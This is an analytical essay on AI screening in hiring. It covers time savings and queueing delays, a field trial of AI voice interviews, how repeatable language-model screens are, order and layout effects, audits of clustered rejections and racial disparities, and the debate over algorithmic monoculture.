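| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
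| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued the two-stage design almost as much as one in which the AI only makes suggestions, although in the two-stage design a human may never see their application. Many of them may have pictured themselves on the shortlist. A human would consider the other 570 applicants in the review after a rejection, but that feature had a smaller effect.

Participants valued that review about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were more common. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants partly value the right itself. But the descriptions did not include how often a review succeeded, and participants were choosing between imaginary systems and had not just lost a job.

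Who makes the decision may matter less to applicants once they have a real result. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people did an online application exercise and learned whether they had succeeded. Their fairness ratings did not seem to depend on whether the decision came from an algorithm, a manager, or a manager using an algorithm. People who compare two systems side by side may notice a difference that they overlook when they receive a decision from only one. The experiment had no review after a rejection, so it doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues.

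The content of the rejection probably matters too. *Rejected by an AI?* cites earlier research in which applicants took a rejection better if the letter explained why the person hired was more qualified. An automatic email sent before the company has hired anyone cannot include this explanation. The company could write to the 570 after hiring, but someone would still need to compare their applications with the new hire's.

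For some applicants, the main problem is reaching a person. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), blind and low-vision job seekers described being rejected instantly over missing keywords, with no way to reach anyone who might consider their application in context. A review would help them only if the reviewer can and does reverse decisions. Better reactions from applicants don't show that reviewers reverse decisions, so an employer that offers reviews should hide the AI screening score from the reviewer and publish how many rejections the reviews overturn.

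## Where time is saved and where it is lost

The time a two-stage decision takes is a sum:

total time = AI screening time + k × reading time per option + interviews + waiting

Suppose the manager with 600 applications reads more carefully than assumed so far, at three minutes each. Reading them all takes 30 hours. Eight interviews at 1.5 hours each, including preparation and notes, take another 12, for a total of 42 hours. If an AI system instantly cuts the pile to 30, he reads for 1.5 hours and the total falls to 13.5 hours, about a third as long.

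A faster AI system can't improve on this, because the calculation already puts its time at zero. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The interviews now take 12 of the 13.5 hours, so only changes to them could save much more.

Shortening the shortlist saves relatively little time. Cutting it from 60 applications to 10 saves the manager 2.5 hours out of a total of 15, and makes the screen more likely to drop the best applicant.

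Screening time also includes the hours people spend setting up and checking the tool. According to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*, a recruiter at the cybersecurity company Huntress checks whether the tool is using the right signals, adds criteria it missed and reviews the new results. The consultancy West Monroe ran an AI sourcing tool alongside manual selection for six months, found that the tool left out people its reviewers preferred, and had the vendor adjust it. The firm repeats such tests twice a year. If set-up and checking take six hours for one vacancy, the total in the example rises to 19.5 hours and the manager is only about twice as fast. A firm filling the same job 20 times can spread those six hours over all 20 vacancies.

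An idea contest usually has no interviews, so the saving depends almost entirely on k/n. At three minutes each, the 2,947 ideas in the Hyve consumer goods contest would take 147 hours to read, and the 38% that the model kept would take 56. But contests and grant calls often announce their results on a fixed date, in which case screening saves reviewers' hours without making the decision earlier.

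In hiring, screening may save more calendar time than working time. A manager who can spare two hours a day for reading needs 15 days to read 600 applications and one day to read 30. These times hold only if he starts promptly and has no other work to do first.

### Why waiting grows so quickly

Most of the time between an application and an offer is waiting. *Queue & AI*, by Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), applies a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

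average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up, and c measures how much tasks vary in length (their standard deviation divided by their average). The formula assumes that tasks arrive at random. For tasks that average 30 minutes, with c at 1, it gives these waits in working hours:

| Share of time taken up | Average wait before the reviewer starts |
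|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 24.5 hours |

A recruiter who goes from 90% to 95% busy handles about 6% more work, but the average wait more than doubles. When she has slack, she can catch up after a busy period. When she has almost none, new applications arrive before she has cleared the backlog. Having more reviewers shortens the wait, but it still rises steeply near full load. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models a platform with 6, 10 or 15 doctors. In all three cases, the chance of delay stays modest until the doctors are about 80% busy and rises sharply near full load.

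The formula also shows that AI can shorten the average task but lengthen the queue. Suppose a recruiter needs exactly 30 minutes for every file. With AI help, nine files in ten take 10 minutes, but one in ten takes 150 because the AI misread something that she has to sort out later. The average falls to 24 minutes. If a file arrives every hour on average, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to about 33. If one arrives every 32 minutes on average, which nearly overloaded her before, the wait falls from 225 minutes to 146. So when AI occasionally makes mistakes that take a long time to fix, it helps nearly overloaded teams most and can slow down teams that were coping.

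Bartolucci and Vivo add that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if checking its output and fixing its mistakes together take less human time than doing the work by hand. A screen meets this condition more easily than AI drafting does because nobody normally checks the 570 rejections, so some of the time the manager saves comes from not finding the screen's mistakes.

### A trial in which AI did the interviews

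The best evidence on where AI screening saves and loses time comes from a hiring experiment in Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose, and 78% of those who chose picked the AI.

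The AI and human interviewers used the same guide of up to 14 topics. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. If a human had done the interview, that person also made the decision.

The AI interviewer passed everyone on to the human decision, so the trial shows the effect of using AI for an earlier step, not of using it to screen people out. Before the researchers assigned interviewers, a separate algorithm had turned away some online applicants who gave too little detail on their forms.

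Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got offers, compared with 8.70% of those a human interviewed. They were also more likely to start the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and to be there a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). Almost half of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI group would stay for less time. The 2025 version of the paper also gives the time each step took for online applicants who started a job. Averages are in brackets after the medians.

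| Step | Human interviewer, days | AI interviewer, days |
|---|---|---|
| Application to first interview attempt | 0.51 (1.93) | 0.32 (0.56) |
| Interview to offer | 2.58 (6.14) | 6.69 (11.46) |
| Offer to first day at work | 12.00 (11.59) | 12.00 (12.69) |
| Whole process | 19 (19.67) | 22 (24.71) |

The AI saved about four and a half hours before the interview, but the wait for a decision afterwards was four days longer. The median AI interview lasted under ten minutes, so the applications spent those extra days waiting for someone to review them, not being reviewed.

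Jabarian and Henkel attribute the delay to recruiters taking longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. This is plausible, because a recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide immediately. But other things may have contributed. The firm sent three times as many applications to the AI as to human interviewers, and the same recruiters had to review them all. Human interviewers also ended far more conversations early, for instance when the applicant lived too far away, while the AI tended to continue and leave a longer record to review. The interval also includes the test, which some applicants may have put off without a recruiter on the phone to prompt them.

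The evidence for a longer total time is weaker than that for a longer wait after the interview. The three-day difference in medians could arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the figures cover only people who were hired, who may differ between the two conditions. The delay did little visible harm, as applicants accepted 92.1% of offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a gap that may be due to chance. The firm still ended up with more people at work per applicant, which an employer might consider worth three extra days.

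AI interviews are convenient for applicants because they can be held at any hour. Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the AI interviews held through the software company Ribbon take place between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. But a midnight interview shortens the hiring process only if a recruiter reviews it soon afterwards.

Jabarian and Henkel also estimated when AI interviews pay for themselves. In a low-wage market such as the Philippines, they estimated that a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI one between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set the system up. At the lowest AI price the firm breaks even after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest it never does. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs $6.37, it breaks even after about 2,000 to 3,000. The calculation leaves out the recruiter's review, so it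 overstates the savings from AI if recruiters take longer to judge AI interviews.

### Consistent interviews and inconsistent recruiters

The AI made the interviews more alike, but offer rates still varied widely among the 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 applications with each type of interview. Recruiters who made offers more often after human interviews also tended to do so after AI interviews, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two rates.

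That figure probably overstates the role of personal strictness. Walk-in applicants received offers at a far higher rate than online applicants, so a recruiter who mostly saw walk-ins would have a high rate in both conditions. The correlation was 0.47 among online applicants but still 0.83 among walk-ins. Recruiters also differed in their local applicants and client companies.

In a 2026 revision focused on consistency, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that when a firm spreads interviews over many recruiters, differences in how the recruiters conduct them add noise to the information the firm uses to decide, and that AI reduces this noise while still responding to each applicant. The 2025 transcripts fit this account. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But recruiters also scored fuller interviews higher, so the extra offers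 might partly reflect recruiters being impressed by a tidy conversation. The better retention makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasted up to four months and that productivity was no different. Zhao and Wei note that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. They add that the results come from one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

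The trial gives a manager with 600 applications more reason to be wary of AI interviews than of résumé screens. A screen that passes on 30 applications shortens the queue for human review, but an AI interviewer that talks to every applicant lengthens it unless the firm moves the time recruiters save into reviewing. In principle PSG's recruiters had that time, because they no longer had to conduct the calls. Perhaps they put the calls still in their diaries first and left the recordings for later because no applicant was waiting on the phone.

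### What the throughput claims leave out

Developers and vendors usually report a much bigger gain. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, tested their own screening system on 64 applicants for a Python programming job. They report 1.70 hours per qualified candidate with the system, compared with 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter. Their formula is

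hours per qualified candidate = screening time / (q × R) + technical interview time / P

where q is the share of applicants who are qualified (about a third), R is the share of qualified people the system passes (16 of 21), and P is the share of those it passes who are qualified (16 of 18). The recruiter needed about 56 minutes per applicant, including messages to candidates and checks of their public profiles, and the system about 18.

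The 1.70 hours include more than an hour of the system's running time, which needs no one's time, and a half-hour technical interview, the only part that involves a person. The formula leaves out the recruiter's check of the candidates the system puts forward, although the recruiter makes the final decision. If that check took the usual 56 minutes, it would add just over an hour of human work for each qualified candidate. People would then spend about 1.6 hours in total, still about half of the recruiter's 3.33.

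The time saving is believable for this job, but the test supports little beyond that. It used one recruiter's decisions as the right answers, so it counted every decision he made as correct. The system also rejected 5 of the 21 people he would have advanced, and the hours saved don't account for any loss to the employer from those rejections.

Workable (2026), a recruitment software vendor, reports that its AI agent evaluated 1.2 million applications for nearly 12,000 jobs in about six months. The agent contacted more than 350,000 of the applicants, typically within minutes, and passed nearly 200,000 on to recruiters or hiring managers. That is about 100 applications per job, with 17 people passed on. If each of the 17 had a half-hour conversation, those conversations would take more than eight hours per job. The announcement does not include the time people actually spent. Its only example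 of a complete hire is a senior post at a UK care charity, which took seven days to fill.

Other claims describe only one stage of hiring. Reworked's *AI Interview Agents Redefine the Job Application* says that the chatbot Olivia completes screening in under 48 hours, where older systems took five to seven days. If that is right, an employer whose whole process took 19 days, as it did with PSG's human interviewers, saves three to five days at best, provided that no later stage slows down. Reworked also says that Unilever cut its time-to-hire by 75% after adopting AI video interviews and predictive analytics. Without a comparison group, the effect of the AI can't be separated from that of reorganising the process at the same time.

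In Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025), the head of the AI recruiting company Braintrust says time-to-hire has improved greatly because recruiters are free to concentrate on the later stages. PSG's process, however, slowed down in those stages. Both could be true of different firms, depending on whether recruiters turn to the later stages once the AI takes over the earlier ones.

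### What fills the saved time

More applications take up some of the time saved. IT Brew cites data from the hiring platform Greenhouse showing about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2017. Huntress gets between 600 and more than 2,000 per role. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026) attributes part of the growth to job seekers who use AI to apply.

If the running example had 2,000 applicants, reading every application would take 100 hours. A screen that still passes on 30 keeps the manager's work at 13.5 hours but lets through 1.5% of applicants instead of 5%. One that still passes on 5% gives him 100 applications, which take five hours to read. As applications increase, a fixed number lowers each applicant's chance of having a person read their application, while a fixed percentage gives the manager more to read. Employers who don't choose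 between the two will probably end up with a fixed number, because it is easier to set.

Additional vacancies can take up the time saved. A recruiter who needs a third of the time per vacancy may get three times as many vacancies, which leaves her as busy as before. If she was 90% busy and each task now takes a third of the time, the queueing formula gives a wait about a third as long as before. Without the extra vacancies, she would be 30% busy and the wait would be about a sixtieth as long as before.

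Busy recruiters also check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the best response to a longer queue is to check fewer AI outputs, concentrating on the riskier ones, because every minute spent on one file delays the rest. *Operating Imperfect AI*, by Wang and Rachev (2026), similarly finds that when AI settles the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to people, the policy that minimises the firm's costs sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows. When the AI becomes less reliable, the best policy is to send them more, which is difficult if they are already overloaded. Past a certain load, no policy keeps both the errors and the queue under control.

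These are mathematical models without hiring data, and they count costs to the firm. In hiring, such a policy would make an applicant's chance of being read by a person depend on how many others applied that week. Employers also risk losing candidates when they are slow, which the models treat only as a cost of delay. A recruiter at Huntress told IT Brew that if the company takes two weeks to reply, a good candidate may already have accepted another offer.

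Even so, shortening the human review is a poor way to save time once a screen is in place. If the manager reads the 30 applications for one minute each instead of three, he saves one hour out of 13.5, about 7%, and comes closer to the nominal sign-off that the ICO and the law firms warn about. If he instead read each one for six minutes and a colleague spent three hours on a random sample of the rejections, the total would rise to 18 hours, still less than half of the original 42.

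## Whether the same options would win again

If the company with 600 applications ran its search twice, the same person would get the job only if the screen passed her on and the manager picked her each time. Employers can easily test whether the screen is consistent by rerunning the software, but the manager's choice is harder to test and affects the outcome just as much.

### The chance of the same winner

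For a fixed shortlist, the chance that two independent runs end with the same winner is the sum of the squared choice probabilities:

P(same winner twice) = p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₖ²

p₁ is the chance that candidate 1 wins a single run, p₂ is the chance for candidate 2, and so on. The table shows the result for a shortlist of five.

| Candidate | Chance of winning one run | Chance of winning both |
|---|---|---|
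| A | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1 | 0.325 |

Two runs choose the same candidate less than a third of the time, even though Candidate A is a clear favourite and the screen produces the same shortlist every time. Agreement can therefore rise only if the shortlist gets shorter or the people choosing from it become more consistent. The next table assumes that the other candidates keep their relative chances.

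| Situation | Chance of the same winner |
|---|---|
| Five candidates, as above | 33% |
| Only A, B and C on the shortlist | 43% |
| Only A and B on the shortlist | 59% |
| Five candidates, but A wins 80% of runs | 65% |
| Thirty candidates with equal chances | 3% |

Two runs would agree 90% of the time only if the favourite won about 95% of runs, and few hiring decisions are likely to be that clear.

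Neither way of raising agreement guarantees better hires. A shorter shortlist means more false rejections. And if the AI ranked A first and half of the managers simply followed it, agreement would rise from 33% to 58% without anyone judging the candidates better.

The probabilities have to cover everyone who might receive the shortlist. Suppose Maria always picks A and Jonas always picks B. Each is consistent, but if the company gives the shortlist to whoever is free, and that is equally likely to be either of them, two runs will produce the same choice only half the time.

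An unreliable screen lowers agreement. If it leaves A off the list in a fifth of runs, and the other four options split A's chance of winning in those runs, agreement falls from 33% to 27%.

An employer can estimate its own figure by giving an old shortlist to several managers and calculating the share of pairs who pick the same candidate. Six managers form 15 pairs. If three pick A, two pick B and one picks C, four pairs agree, so the estimate is 27%. Adding up the squares of the observed shares would give 39%, which is too high because it counts each manager as agreeing with themselves. The test covers only how managers judge the paperwork, because a candidate can't repeat the same interview afresh for each manager.

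### Screens that change their minds

A fixed classifier gives the same input the same score every time, so Bommasani and colleagues could get pymetrics to score a random sample of 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. But 61 of the 1,000 had to be dropped because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years. A screen that keeps learning, such as the exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration*, is designed to change its scores.

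Language models are less likely to give the same result twice, because they choose their words partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but the answers can still vary, so Roy and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each résumé at temperature zero.

In one of the clearest tests, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen the same 1,131 research paper records twice under the same conditions. The two runs kept nearly the same number of records, 493 and 509, but the decisions differed on 94 of the 1,131 records (8.3%).

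Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, each run found about 83%. Keeping every record that either run had kept would have found 87%, but would have meant reading about 10% more records. An employer could also screen applications twice and keep any that either run kept. However, both runs missed 40 of the relevant records, and a third run might well have missed most of them too.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, studied repeatability in hiring. They created a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each of 200 job postings, then screened all 600 pairs in two ways with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the one-call version, the model read the posting and the résumé together and gave one score from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's. The application passed if the average of the two scores was at least 0.75.

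In the two-agent version, one agent saw only the résumé and the other saw only the posting. They exchanged messages, usually over about eight model calls, and fixed rules turned their changing scores into a pass or a fail. The candidate's agent could cite evidence from the résumé but could not add any.

Gao and Jiang ran the borderline applications three times each way. The two-agent version rejected some of them for lack of matching skills before any exchange, and the table covers the other 191.

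| | GPT-5.5, one call | GPT-5.5, two agents | Opus 4.7, one call | Opus 4.7, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, all 600 applications | 33.3% | 39.3% | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate, borderline applications | 4.5% | 26.2% | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| Borderline applications that passed some runs and failed others | 2 | 28 | 5 | 21 |
| The same, with the one-call cut-off lowered to match the two-agent pass rate | 15 | 28 | 14 | 21 |

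At its original cut-off, the one-call screen looks almost perfectly repeatable, but it rejected nearly every borderline application, which makes consistent results easy to get. With a cut-off that passed roughly as many applications as the two agents did, the number with mixed results rose from 2 to 15 for GPT-5.5. About a quarter of the applications that passed at least once at that cut-off also failed at least once, compared with 44% for the two agents. Employers testing a screen should therefore check how many passes recur, because any strict screen will have high overall agreement.

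Switching between the one-call and two-agent screens changed which applications passed more than rerunning the same screen did. When GPT-5.5 repeated the one-call screen, 74% to 87% of the applications that passed either run passed both. Between one-call and two-agent runs with similar pass rates, only 35% to 43% did. With GPT-5.5, the two agents passed 42 borderline applications that the one-call screen rejected but rejected six strong ones that the one-call screen passed, so they were not simply more lenient.

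Gao and Jiang then took the applications that had passed all three runs and ran them three more times. Of the 56 that the two agents had passed, 45 passed all three new runs, as did 60 of the 71 that the one-call screen had passed. The two agents were less likely to pass an application in all three new runs if only they had consistently passed it before (11 of 20) than if both procedures had (34 of 36). That difference was clear for GPT-5.5 but could be chance for Opus 4.7.

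GPT-5.5 wrote these résumés, and there were no real hires to show which procedure chose better. The instability should still concern employers, because the screening decision matters most for borderline applications. Employers may also be unable to tell whether they are rerunning the same model. Anthropic's service reported only the general name of Opus 4.7, so Gao and Jiang could not record a dated version for any of their runs.

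### Wording, order and layout

An AI screen is most likely to select the same applicants again when it is rerun on exactly the same input. In practice, the prompt, the order of the applications and the layout of the résumés change.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested three versions of the same instructions on nine models and measured how often each model picked the better-qualified of two candidates. When a person reworded the prompt, accuracy held up better in the stronger models. GPT-5 stayed at 94% and Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 97% to 95%, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69%.

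The models were less consistent when the candidates were equally qualified and the right response was to decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the time with the original prompt and 72% of the time after a language model reworded it. Near-ties are common when hundreds of people apply for one job, so a harmless-looking edit to the prompt could change who gets through.

The order of the applications affects which one a model picks when it compares them directly. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés in both orders. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. With four résumés, the strongest did best in last place. But *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language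 Models* (2026) reports that many models favour résumés near the start of the list, so an employer has to test its own model.

Order bias can make repeatability and fairness conflict. If the company always lists applications by date, the result is repeatable, but the same applicants benefit every time. If it shuffles them, no one is consistently favored, but the winner depends on the shuffle. To get both when comparing résumés in a list, the company has to run many orders and combine the results. Four résumés have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so for longer lists it would have to use a sample. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem.

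AI screening can be sensitive to layout even when the model scores each option on its own. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 102 candidate profiles for 17 occupations and presented each in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a file. The qualifications were the same in all five. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao used the scores to compare pairs of candidates.

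Changing the presentation altered the results of between 29% and 46% of these comparisons. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the models at spotting the stronger candidate, 30% of results changed. Some of these changes were only from a tie to a slight preference, and much larger models may do better. With simple keyword matching, only 4% to 5% of results changed, but it ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. Its results were also expected to be stable because the rewritten résumés mostly kept the keywords.

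Switching to another model is an even bigger change. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models judged the same résumés and disagreed on the final verdict for 39% of them.

An employer can make any of these screens appear repeatable by scoring each application once and storing the score. This is sensible record-keeping, but it only preserves the result of one run. A borderline applicant who would pass 60% of runs gets the same verdict in two separate runs 52% of the time. If each verdict is instead the majority of five runs, agreement between two verdicts rises to 57%, and with 21 runs it rises to 71%. Extra runs help more with applicants who are further from the cut-off, but it would be more honest to treat the closest cases as ties and pass them to a person.

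### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence on how a repeatable screen affects applicants comes from the pymetrics records. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same person across employers, which is impossible in a study of a single firm.

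Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would be roughly 3% and 1 in 6,000. This comparison is rough because positions reject different shares of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and still found that rejections clustered far more than independent decisions would produce.

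The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The clustering is much better supported, because it appeared at every number of applications and more than 500,000 people had applied more than once.

Repeated rejections of the same applicant could have three causes. In rare cases, employers used the same model. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two positions served by the same model got identical scores. More often, the models differed but drew on the same stored game results. Some applicants may also have suited none of the jobs. The records contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can tell how many rejections were mistakes.

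To find out whether people could avoid rejection by applying elsewhere, the researchers looked at the sample they had run through all 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also drew positions only from those that shared applicants with the jobs each person had actually applied for. People would then need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation only puts someone in the pool that a recruiter may look at, so getting an interview would take more applications.

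For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used a 2022 study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US employers. The number of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what independent decisions would produce, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that clustering is a feature of centralised screening. But Kline and his co-authors had made their résumés about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in quality, so employers who judged them well without software would also tend to reject the same people.

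The independent employers were not more lenient overall, either. They called back only about a quarter of applications, so about 6% of people who sent ten applications would be expected to get no callbacks. A callback is harder to get than a recommendation, but applicants care about how many rejections they get as well as how those rejections cluster.

Bommasani and colleagues also checked for racial disparities, using the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply. It flags a group's pass rate if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

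| | Pass rate across all positions | Positions that broke the rule | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic applicants | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White applicants | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes the 80% rule, which matches what pymetrics had published about itself. Some individual positions break the rule, but pooling hides this because a model that favours one group can offset another that favours a different one. At those positions, equal pass rates would have meant about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants. A vendor that pools its clients' data for an audit can therefore report a passing result while some employers run models that break the rule.

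The racial figures include only the 40% of applicants who gave their race, and only positions where at least 30 people did. An employer with a position that breaks the rule isn't necessarily breaking the law, since it may be able to justify its test.

The audit is also limited by its data, which end in 2022, before language models became common in hiring. The data come from one vendor that screens people with online games, which is unusual. Bommasani and colleagues also counted "do not recommend" as a rejection without seeing what managers did next. This is reasonable with more than 2,000 applications per position, but if managers advanced some people from that group, fewer people would have been rejected everywhere they applied than the audit counted.

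### Different models that reject the same people

Buying from different vendors may not be enough for employers to avoid the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models, each from a different company. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them in fewer than half of those trials. It tested each model after its initial training on text and again after post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

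Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. This rise could mean that the models got better at choosing between candidates. One candidate loses each comparison, so ten models that always found the better one would exclude close to 50% of candidates, while ten that guessed at random would exclude only about 0.2%. Bone and colleagues found some evidence of improvement, since skills, degrees and job history explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices after post-training, up from 9.3%.

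Differences in merit can't explain the gaps between demographic groups, because the versions of each profile differed only in name and graduation date. Candidates over 40 were excluded 20.1% of the time and younger ones 14.5%. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. If one of these models marks down an older applicant, that applicant will probably face the same bias at the next employer, even if it uses a different model. The size of the gap in real hiring is uncertain, because the profiles were short lists of traits rather than full résumés and the models were fairly small.

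### Testable mistakes and second chances

Repeatability made these audits possible. Nobody could show 1,000 applicants to 495 managers and be sure that the managers' moods stayed the same. If a screen produces the same result every time, an employer can change one fact and see what happens, find a fault, and correct it for everyone at once, whereas a person's mistakes are harder to find and fix.

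The drawback is that when firms share a screen, like the five in the earlier example, a wrongly rejected applicant is rejected again at each one, whereas varying human judges would give her a second chance. Philosophers and computer scientists call this use of a shared screen an algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overstated. They point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose, so a shared screen leaves just as many people without work as varied screens would. One rejection also doesn't have to mean rejection everywhere, since the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. Varied judges give more second chances to people who can send more applications, who tend to be wealthier. Bias is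 also easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

They accept one objection, that independent judges collectively know more. The earlier example with three applicants shows why. Rosa is the best, followed by Sam and Tom, and two firms each hire one person, so one applicant is always left without a job. If both firms use the same ranking, with the accuracy assumed before, that applicant is Rosa 14.3% of the time. If each firm has its own equally accurate ranking, it is Rosa 11.6% of the time.

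In a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, each firm can do best for itself by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, even though the firms would together hire better people if they all kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one could combine many algorithms into a single better one, but they doubt this is practical.

Their argument about numbers is convincing for the labour market as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who is wrongly rejected. They also assume that any decent algorithm would respond when someone gains a qualification or does well in a job. They call a system that forwards one score from firm to firm a caricature, yet pymetrics came fairly close to it by reusing the same game results for 330 days. An applicant who played badly could not have changed the result by applying again the next month with a better résumé.

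Employers can give lower-ranked applicants a chance and still keep the screen testable. In the running example, the screen could send the top 27 applicants to the manager and fill the other three places by lottery from the next 60. If the company stores the random numbers, it can reproduce the draw for an auditor. Someone who ranks in that group of 60 at ten employers with the same screen would then have a 40% chance of reaching at least one manager, compared with no chance without the lottery.
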